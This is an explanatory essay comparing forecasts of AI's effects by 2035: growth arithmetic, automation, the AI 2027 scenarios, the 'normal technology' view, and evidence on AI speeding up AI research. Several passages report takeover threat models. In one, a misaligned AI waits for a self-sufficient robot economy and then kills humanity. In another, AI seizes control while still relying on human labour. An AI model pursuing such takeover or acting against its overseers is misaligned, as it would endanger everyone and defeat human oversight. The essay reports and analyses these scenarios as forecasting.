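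By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. Kokotajlo expects Americans to live in new buildings put up by robots and to feel very wealthy compared with a decade earlier. He is less confident about their social lives and politics. He thinks today's political factions would collapse and new ones form around different issues, much as the Industrial Revolution changed people's religions and ideologies as well as their incomes. People would still think at their usual speed, which would slow social change. But they'd be talking constantly to AI assistants that think 100 times as fast, so he expects the change to be rapid by human standards.

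The most detailed description of 2035 is of a future that its authors think unlikely. They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside greed and personal interest.

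### Many people share the benefits

AI might also make most people richer without a treaty. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published a 13-page plan for this in April 2026 (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). Under the plan, AI companies would help pay for a national fund that gave every American a share in the growth from AI. The government would tax capital gains more and payrolls less, since robots would be doing most of the work. Employers would try four-day weeks at full pay.

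These measures would replace lost wages, but Kokotajlo also worries that governments will have less reason to care about citizens once the economy no longer needs their work. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has a generous income while a committee controls the AIs, so a large dividend doesn't show that power is widely shared. Better evidence would be that citizens could remove the people in charge of AI, or could choose among several comparable AIs from companies that didn't answer to the same person. Plan A tries to secure that choice by letting companies in many countries catch up with the leaders and by making them publish how they train their models.

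Some economists expect changes that are large but much slower than those in *AI 2027*. In a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled the American economy up to 2030 under three assumptions about AI. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth under the most modest assumption. Under the most extreme, it does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. If growth stayed at that rate after 2030, output would double by 2035. Living standards could improve greatly while most people kept working.

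The effect on workers would depend partly on choices that have little to do with the technology. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes two outcomes for a world where AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work, many new kinds of job appear and the economy booms. In the other, AI causes severe economic disruption.

### From fast thinking to factories

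All these futures require AI to change the physical world, and thinking faster doesn't automatically do that. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts by the early 2030s at every task they could do remotely, and to be able to do physical work a year or two later. After that, only physical limits would hold back progress. On this schedule, by 2035 machines might have been able to do every job for only a year or two, and most of what they could build would not exist yet.

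Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on building, testing and waiting. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would reduce the four years to about two weeks, but the project would still take six years. To finish much sooner, the AI would have to shorten the physical work too, for example by running more tests at once, replacing some of them with simulations, or converting existing factories.

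Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says that a shortage of computing power could slow AI research, while regulations and the time needed to build factories could slow the automation of everything else. If both obstacles were serious, AI would improve a little and automate a little more of the economy, the proceeds would fund further improvement, and the world would take decades to transform. The AI Futures Project thinks better AI researchers could get around the shortage of computing power by using the same chips more efficiently. Superintelligence could then arrive while factories were still ordinary, and help to replace them.

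*AI 2027* describes robots being built in converted car factories. America makes about a million cars a month, so a company that bought a tenth of the factories could perhaps make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can easily afford them. Its AIs design the robots, telephone every supplier to track the parts, and watch the factory workers through cameras to tell them exactly what to install. Good simulations reduce the amount of real-world testing the robots need. Output grows to a million robots a month during 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is about five times as fast as factories were converted during the Second World War, and that they are very uncertain about it.

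Perfect instructions would prevent many mistakes and delays, which were common in wartime factories, but they wouldn't supply a specialised machine that no one had built yet. Much therefore depends on how quickly robots and factories could make more robots and factories.

Kokotajlo and colleagues infer from the output of a car factory that a fully robotic economy under superintelligent management might double in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year, which together weigh about 1.5 million tons. Judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues also think that much more advanced machines might eventually double as fast as living things do, since plants and insects can double in weeks and some algae in hours.

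The comparison with a car factory is rough, because the plant in Shanghai buys its steel, chips and electricity from a huge network of suppliers, while a robotic economy would have to double its mines and power stations as well as the final factory. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the robots to rely on human mines at first. They think superintelligences would later find new deposits, including on the seabed, and develop better ways to refine ore, perhaps using fusion power. The algae show that matter can reproduce very quickly, but we can't infer from them how long it would take to invent a useful industry that could do the same.

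Cotra's proposed milestone for the end of this process is a "self-sufficient AI population", a term used in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. It consists of AI systems and all the machinery that supports them, and it exists once the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves even if every human suddenly died. At first they might only need to improve their code so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would need robots to repair power stations, mine pure quartz, turn it into chips and build new data centres. To keep growing, they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, which would require science that people have never done.

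An AI could have all the necessary skills and still not be self-sufficient, if people ran the power stations and never gave it the robots. Cotra doesn't expect this to cause a long delay, because AI companies are eager to automate their own work, face little regulation, and could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. At the start of 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, or by early 2036.

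The milestone matters most in the scenario where people lose control. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its electricity, and the AI in *AI 2027* waits until the robot economy covers much of the planet before killing people. Cotra warns that AI could take control earlier, while it still relied on people for physical work. A shortage of robots would make extinction less likely, but it wouldn't rule out a takeover.

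### The arithmetic of growth

If output grows at a constant rate *g* from 2026 to 2035, it is multiplied by (1 + *g*)^9.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output in 2035 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.4 |
| 15% | 5 years | 3.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10.6 |
| 100% | 1 year | 512 |

The starting date matters almost as much as the rate. If growth stayed at 2% until 2030 and then jumped to 30%, output in 2035 would be 4 times the 2026 level, compared with 10.6 times if 30% growth began in 2026. If growth jumped to 100% in 2030, output would be 35 times the 2026 level.

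The AI Futures Project's scenarios are near the bottom of the table or below it. *AI 2040* says in a footnote that world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out to an average of 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months. In *AI 2027*, growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of 32. An economy that used to double every 20 years would then double every seven or eight months, and roughly triple each year.

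Most economists consider such rates wildly implausible. On *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, one speaker joked that economists would find a forecast of 10% growth by 2035 insanely high, while people in AI would find it insanely low.

One reason for scepticism is the record of earlier forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that progress in computing would accelerate economic growth, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious change in the trend. In the years it covered, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that growth has sped up by several orders of magnitude over human history, so a further acceleration would have precedents. Kurzweil's failed prediction shows that much better computers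 weren't enough to speed up growth, but it is weaker evidence about machines that could replace nearly all workers, because none existed in those years.

Another objection is that work AI can't do, or that people won't let it do, could hold back everything else. Suppose AI takes over the tasks of 90 workers in an economy of 100, but every unit of output still needs a fixed amount of the other 10's work, which AI can't do. If the 90 move into those jobs, output can rise tenfold but no further. Growth of 30% a year would roughly reach that limit by 2035, then stop until AI could do more.

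The result depends on the fixed proportions. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) discusses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and is zero in the example. If machines could replace the remaining workers even imperfectly, the ceiling on output would be higher, and if the replacement were easy enough, there would be no ceiling. People still do about 15% of the work in Plan A's 2035. If that work were essential and had to grow in proportion with output, output could rise less than sevenfold, far short of 200-fold. The scenario therefore depends on AI being able to do most of the remaining work or find ways around it. That is plausible for AI at the level of top experts, but less so for jobs where customers or the law require a human.

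Regulation could slow growth too. The AI Futures Project's answer is the special economic zones, but they would work better for robot factories than for hospitals or housing. Even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American drug regulator approves new medicines at record speed, yet approval still seems painfully slow compared with the rate of invention.

### What would depend on politics

| | Who holds power | How people live | Growth | What exists |
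|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A misaligned AI | Almost everyone has been dead since 2030 | A robot economy that doubles in under a year | Satellites around the sun, factories and laboratories across the Earth |
| Control by a few | A small committee, or institutions that took its power back | Basic income, makeshift jobs | No figure for 2035 | Robots everywhere, fusion power, settlements in space |
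| Agreed delay | National governments, with many AI companies | A dividend of $1 million or more, and few jobs | About 100% a year | Robot-built housing, huge industrial zones |
| Broad prosperity | Elected governments, if institutions hold | Wages plus a share of AI profits | Perhaps 15% a year | More of everything, but no detailed account |

In all four branches, AI takes over a large share of today's paid work before 2035. In the three where people survive, most people's incomes depend increasingly on who owns or taxes AI. America and China make the most important decisions in each of the AI Futures Project's stories, while other countries mainly adjust to those decisions.

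People couldn't necessarily tell from economic data whether the AI shared its makers' goals. *AI 2027* describes 2028 in almost the same words in both endings, with soaring growth and workers who are happy for AI to replace them, but the AI has those goals in only one ending.

Political choices could affect this, since a government could insist on AI whose reasoning people can check, or give researchers more time. But good choices might not be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that their slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about how easily the company can correct its AI's goals. Politics more directly influences who supervises the AI, whether countries race, and how they distribute the income. The vote in *AI 2027* is 6 to 4, so it would have been a tie if one member of the majority had switched sides.

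### How far to trust these descriptions

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the forecasting they attempt in *AI 2027* impossible, and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They say the scenario is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends, than afterwards, when AI begins to speed up its own development. The independent scenarios give little help with 2035 because they end too early. Those from the Centre for Future Generations stop around 2029, and those from the British government and the Anthropic economists stop at 2030.

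The most fragile assumption is the speed of the physical build-up. In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month about 16 months after a superhuman AI researcher arrives, and the takeover comes less than three years after that arrival. If the AI researcher arrived at the end of 2030, the latest date that counts as a short timeline, the same pace would lead to a million robots a month in spring 2032 and a takeover in late 2033.

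Kokotajlo and colleagues thought AI's progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in their story. If everything after the superhuman AI researcher took five times as long, robot production would reach a million a month in 2037 and the takeover would come in about 2045. AI would be far ahead of human researchers by 2035, but most homes, factories and streets would look much as they do now.

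## The cases for slower change and the 2035 they expect

AI could change the world slowly even if it keeps improving quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it will spread through the economy over several decades, as electricity did, with people in charge of it throughout. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to take over all human work and make the economy grow very fast, but gives only even odds that this will happen by 2040. None of them thinks AI is likely to automate its own research and then transform everything else within a few years.

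### Four stages between an invention and its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, not a separate species that will decide its own future. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They present their view of AI as a description of today's technology, a prediction, and advice about how to treat it.

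A new method has to go through several stages before it changes society. Researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, and individuals start to use the products. Much later, organisations and laws change to make full use of them. The table follows slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which give each stage its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
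|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Scores on standard tests | Researchers crowd into the same approaches, and AI now has to learn from real use |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps people | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

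A better model doesn't automatically make a better product, because it may still be unreliable. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, scores 70% on a test. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, points out that the agent might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a business can safely give it those. But it could also fail unpredictably 30% of the time at any task, and then somebody has to check everything. An agent of this second kind would complete a job of ten such tasks without a mistake only about 3% of the time (0.7^10).

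The agent tests that Narayanan's team examined don't distinguish between these cases, so the team measured reliability directly. It looked at whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, recognised their own mistakes and avoided disastrous ones. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

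Safety concerns slow adoption further. The hospital software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly flagging cases that doctors were already treating. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in high-stakes uses to stay slow because developers struggle to catch such errors in advance and regulators often insist on caution.

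The last stage takes longest. Factories used to run on one big steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept the rest, which didn't work well. According to Narayanan, it took 40 years to discover that electricity could carry power wherever it was needed, which let owners lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to train and hire people differently, under new labour laws. He thinks the same kind of change has not really started with AI, even among software engineers, who adopted it early.

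Unlike AI, an electric generator couldn't advise the owner on how to rearrange the factory. Newman's fast scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* has AI adapting to a job as a new employee would, which would let businesses skip much of the reorganisation. I find the electricity comparison most convincing where other people have to agree to a change, as in courts and hospitals. It is least convincing inside an AI company, which can reorganise its own work quickly and knows better than anyone what its models can do. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AI took over AI research by 2030.

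In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular piece of evidence for fast diffusion, that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. They argue that two months is long enough to attract curious people but not to change how anyone works, and that the figure had only doubled a year later. They admit that AI feels faster than earlier technologies. They explain that people who got the internet in the 1990s waited years for prices to fall and learned about it in the meantime. A new AI feature reaches everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use it.

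### Why people would end up supervising AI

Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a result that somebody is accountable for. AI has mainly sped up the second part, which was perhaps a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *p* of a job *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at one third, an AI that codes ten times as fast makes the whole job go 1.43 times as fast, and one that codes instantly raises this only to 1.5.

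He therefore expects jobs to shift towards the parts that AI doesn't speed up. He thinks office workers will come to operate AI much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also compares the shift to the move from rowing boats, where the rower both powers and steers the boat, to modern ships, where engines provide the power and dozens of specialists decide where to go. In AI research, he expects effort to shift increasingly from building systems to evaluating them, and suggests that perhaps half the papers at a major conference should be about evaluation.

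His reason is that AI learns best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether code runs, but not so easily whether anyone needed the program. Jobs have also survived AI before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now than there were then.

But AI might also learn to do the deciding and checking. Narayanan's answer is partly political. He says that letting AIs own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy whatever goals the AIs had, so governments should prevent it. Even if he is right that people should keep the supervising jobs, they might not. In *AI 2027*, officials hand over decisions because the AI's advice is so good. A business would find it expensive to keep people in charge of decisions if its competitors were handing theirs to AI.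 Narayanan accepts that preventing this will take hard political work.

### Whether self-improving AI would change the argument

Narayanan thinks self-improvement, human-like AI, an AI-driven economic transformation and superintelligence could each happen without the others, though many people in AI treat them as one chain of events. Self-improvement could also mean very different things. A company could say that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only suggested thousands of small changes, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked, as simpler systems have done for years. At the other extreme, an AI could replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects self-improvement in the near future to make AI faster and more efficient, because those gains are easy to measure, but he doubts it will do much for creativity,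 which nobody knows how to test well.

He thinks the economic transformation doesn't depend on AI improving itself, because today's models could already change the economy enormously even if they stopped improving now. People would still have to make products reliable, connect them to existing systems, give them the unwritten knowledge of each profession and rewrite regulations. He expects people, not new models, to do this work gradually, perhaps over a couple of decades.

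Narayanan argues that many of the limits on what a superintelligence could do lie outside the AI. A new medicine often needs trials that involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. No intelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too fast. These examples show that some things would stay slow or impossible, but they don't show how many. An AI that couldn't shorten a clinical trial might still choose much better drugs to test.

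Scott Alexander also objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends mostly on learning and tools, and that better AI will be one more tool. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where enormous calculation gives machines a decisive advantage. They therefore make the testable predictions that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

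### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

In July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* authors attended a two-day workshop meant to find strong disagreements about the near future. To everyone's surprise, the participants found none. The two sides then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Asterisk published that November.

Both sides define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates one part of AI research, for example, some other part will hold up the work, and overall progress will speed up only moderately. They also agreed that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Narayanan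 and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world.

*Lab vs. Life* also contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that each advance will depend on what people learn from using the last one.

Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

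Some of their forecasts already look doubtful. They expected that in early 2029 the world would look basically the same as in 2025 and AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. But AI produced a surge of new mathematics in October 2026, more than two years earlier. The forecast about discoveries has failed if mathematics counts as science and choosing from a list of known problems counts as independence.

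The *AI 2027* team has also moved away from much of the common ground. In the joint statement, its members' median forecasts for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all computer work before 2028. The agreement about the next few years is therefore no longer reassuring, because one side has abandoned the views it was based on.

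### 2035 if AI stays normal

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035. When the *AI 2027* team asked them about 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025. Pressed about later dates, they answered that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who share the *AI 2027* team's view of AI. They think social effects are much harder to predict than technical ones. By their account, the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026 were eerily accurate, but the social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

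Their other statements still imply that the reorganisation of work would be less than half finished in 2035, if it takes about two decades and had hardly begun in July 2026. Most adults would have jobs, but would spend more of the day telling AI what to do, checking the results and taking responsibility for them. Narayanan compares this with the internet. Most office work now goes through it, which would once have sounded crazy, and it wiped out some professions, but its effect on productivity was small and took decades to appear.

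A few details are more speculative. Companies might write their own software for each team instead of buying programs made for millions of users, and Narayanan wonders whether there would still be software companies. New medicines would still take years to test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, so 2035 would be early in a long change.

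The journalist Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity doesn't sound very normal. But in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk also recalls someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and promising that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months. California's housing shortage was just as severe in 2026.

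### Full automation, but later

Erdil, who used to work at the research group Epoch AI, expects much greater change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion in which a company's chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed and only its software improves, perhaps enough for ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

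Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

One reason for the later date is that AI still lacks skills that jobs need. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett had earlier debated mainly whether the basic abilities that let people pursue goals in the world are much harder to build than specialised ones such as mathematics. Erdil thought they were. If a job needs ten skills and AI has nine, an employer still needs a person, and the missing skill may be one that nobody noticed because everyone has it.

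His predictions for 2027 suggest what he thinks AI still lacks. By then he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both are harder for AI than they sound. A person learns an unfamiliar game by playing it, and this kind of learning from experience has been difficult for AI.

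He also argues that progress needs many inputs at once. AI could multiply the number of researchers, but they'd still have to share the same chips and learn from the same data. How much this matters depends on how well one input can replace another. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort times the square root of computing power. A hundredfold increase in effort alone would then speed up progress tenfold. But if research needed effort and chips in a fixed proportion, and chips were already the scarce input, the extra effort would add nothing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for a company full of AI researchers, so forecasters who agree about everything else can still differ by years in their predictions.

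The technology writer Ramez Naam tries to estimate the strength of the loop from existing data in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on Noah Smith's blog. He concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the simplest version of the loop, this means each gain leads to another between a tenth and a fifth as large. At one fifth, 100 units of progress would bring 20 more, then 4, then 0.8, and the total would never exceed 125. At one tenth, the limit would be about 111. Naam says that better data could change the result and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith, who is undecided, thinks the question may matter less than people suppose, because AI in 2040 "is going to look godlike" either way.

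Erdil expects most economic growth to come from automation across the whole economy, not from automated AI research. Only a small share of people work in research. If machines could also mine, build, drive and run offices, an economy could grow by making more machines, without waiting for new ideas. Twice as many robots, factories and power stations would produce roughly twice as much, including more robots. Automation on this scale would also give AI research the money for more chips and the experience of millions of real jobs that it lacks. *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, by Erdil and Barnett, therefore discusses AI as many separate systems that develop along with society, instead of a single AGI that appears and changes everything.

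If this is right, the change should be visible in mines, offices and power stations well before AI has far surpassed people, and a secret intelligence explosion inside one company would be unlikely. The argument is weaker if a company can greatly improve its AI using the chips it already has. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether it can.

Erdil's dates have moved much earlier. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in the debate with Barnett, he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. These figures are approximate because the summary's writer had not heard the recording. Still, Erdil's median of 2040 is only 14 years away, which is closer to Barnett's estimate in that debate than to Erdil's.

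Erdil's central forecast is closer to an intermediate timeline than it first appears. If AI has even odds of automating all work by 2040, it probably has better than even odds of automating AI research by then, because research would be automated earlier unless it happened to be the last job automated.

Erdil's median estimate for the end of human work is 2040, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides. If automation spread gradually, AI and robots would already do a large part of today's jobs in 2035, and people would do whatever machines still couldn't. The economy might be growing several times as fast as it does now. This would be much closer to the agreed delay in *AI 2040*, where AI does about 85% of the work, than to the 2035 Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Unlike in *AI 2040*, though, no treaty would be holding AI back.

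### A 2035 in which AI is like the smartphone

The best-known description of an undramatic 2035 is the slow scenario Newman wrote in January 2025. He presented it as the slowest path he could make a good argument for, not as a forecast, and left out wars, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause.

In this scenario, companies struggle to find enough good training data and to justify the cost of larger models. People learn to separate self-contained problems with clear answers from the rest of their work and hand them to AI. But much of the work doesn't divide this way, so by Amdahl's law the total gain stays small. Further progress needs breakthroughs as important as the transformer, and researchers find only one every few years.

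By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. It has disrupted some large companies and some kinds of jobs, and can do things that people in 2020 could hardly have imagined. The economy has changed significantly, but "the overall order of things is not drastically altered". There is still time to make sure AI turns out well.

Nearly two years later, several of the assumptions behind this picture are wrong.

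| Assumption in January 2025 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI finds problems especially hard if they take people more than a few hours | Overtaken in software and mathematics |
| People are still waiting for useful agents well after 2030 | Overtaken in programming |
| AI makes researchers at leading companies only twice as fast | Probably overtaken at Anthropic |
| AI supplies none of the new ideas that further progress needs | In doubt |
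| AI improves mainly at neat tasks with clear answers | Still partly true |
| Businesses adopt AI slowly and unevenly | Still largely true |

The first assumption failed soonest, since by April AI was far ahead of people on Anthropic's training-code test, which takes a person several hours. Coding agents have also spread quickly among programmers, whereas in the slow scenario agents remain mostly disappointing until after 2030. Narayanan's measurements of reliability suggest that other parts of the scenario have held up better.

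The limit on how much AI can speed up research is the most important of the assumptions that events have overtaken. Amdahl's law gives a twofold limit if AI does half the work instantly and people still do the other half. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, each researcher's work has probably sped up by more. Newman's scenario allowed AI to help about this much by 2035, and one company has reached that level about nine years early.

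It is less clear whether AI has produced the kind of idea that AI research needs. The mathematics results show that AI can find new ideas where a computer can check them. Nobody has yet shown that an AI has invented something as useful as the transformer.

For Newman's 2035 to happen, AI would have to remain poor at messy work for years despite rapid progress elsewhere, or institutions would have to limit its use while companies ran short of ways to improve it. Both are possible, but he chose the slowest assumptions he could defend, and within two years AI had progressed faster than several of them allowed, so his 2035 should seem less likely now than when he wrote it.

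### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the joint statement, which means by late 2035. They wrote in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about nearly everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if AI improves fast, so better test scores don't count against their view. They said that neither disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, nor a breakthrough the next day should affect whether readers agreed with them. Most news from the laboratories therefore doesn't help to decide between their view and its rivals. Strong AGI in wide use would be a very late sign, leaving almost no time to prepare.

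One of Narayanan's claims would allow an earlier warning. In July he said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. If hospitals, banks and law firms began using general-purpose agents for high-stakes work without supervision, and the results were good, the barriers he relies on would be falling, and outsiders could see it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their testing project into an early warning system for when agents cross the thresholds that such changes require.

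Narayanan and Kapoor have not published a detailed response to the events of autumn 2026. The most recent essay they list among their important work, in *At a glance*, is from August. According to its title, AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies. Narayanan had described the method in July. The team gives an agent a few thousand dollars and a research problem from a finished but unpublished paper, and the people who spent months on that problem judge the result. This tests judgement well because the agent can't find the answer online, but two cases are very few.

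The essay and METR's report could both be right. A company could work twice as fast while people still chose the questions, as the joint statement predicted for the period before strong AGI. In his keynote, Narayanan said his framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by self-improving AI. METR's finding does not yet show such a discontinuity, but it makes the exception more important than it was in July.

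At the end of November, after METR's report came out, Erdil replied that the evidence was not enough to make a software-only singularity likely. Such a loop would begin with one acceleration by a factor of 1.7, but he doubts that it could continue for many orders of magnitude on the same chips. It would count against his view if a company's progress kept speeding up while its supply of chips and data hardly grew. But companies keep buying chips, so they rarely provide a clean test.

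People who have moved their forecasts earlier still accept part of his case. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with a reader who says that AI in an ordinary job doesn't live up to the claims made about it. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and he calls it naive to think that GPT-6 could do all white-collar work. But he expects superintelligence by 2030. The disagreement is more about whether AI needs these important skills to do AI research than about whether it lacks them.

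Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected when he brought them together. They didn't think the gap between 20% and over 50% was very large, and both said either figure was high enough that the world needed a serious plan.

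## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how far a loop of AI improving AI could go. The closest thing to direct evidence is how much AI already speeds up AI research, and people on both sides say it matters. Figures that came out in the autumn of 2026 point to a large speed-up at Anthropic, uneven gains at OpenAI and, at least until October, no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind.

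### Four patterns

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop for AI researchers, officials, academics and forecasters. The participants often talked past one another because they had different views of how automation would proceed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these views.

| Pattern | How it works | What we would expect to observe |
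|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the research, and each gain brings a larger one | The speed-up rises from about 20% to 10-fold, 100-fold and beyond, and people drop out of the work |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but the results are too small to drive further gains | Automation keeps rising while AI's abilities level off |
| Bottleneck | AI can't do some parts of the work, such as devising whole research programmes | The speed-up stalls, and people stay busy with the parts AI can't do |
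| Expanding work for people | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people's jobs keep changing and companies still need them |

All four cases look the same at first. If AI writes some of a company's code and research goes 20% faster, the company could be in any of them. Later, how much of the research people still do helps to tell the cases apart. In a fizzle, progress would slow down even if AI were doing nearly all the research, whereas in a bottleneck, research is held up by the work that people still have to do.

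Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle the argument in advance, because each camp can explain away results it didn't expect. When they wrote, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean that an explosion is starting, or that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check and AI is only getting closer to the next obstacle.

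### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 60 of them ten times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the project takes 46 hours and goes 2.2 times as fast. If AI does 90 of the hours ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours and goes 5.3 times as fast. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which Narayanan's estimate for software engineers also uses. The speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

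| Share AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

While people still do 40% of the work, making AI much faster barely helps, and extending it to more of the work helps far more. The formula also helps check large claims. To double the pace of a project, AI must speed up at least half of the work, and to make the project ten times as fast, it must speed up at least nine tenths.

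If AI did 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times as fast, the project would take 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. That assumes the list of tasks stays the same. If AI also gave people 20 hours of new work, such as checking its results, the project would take 39 hours and the speed-up would fall to 2.6. In the "expanding work" pattern, people keep finding new work of this kind.

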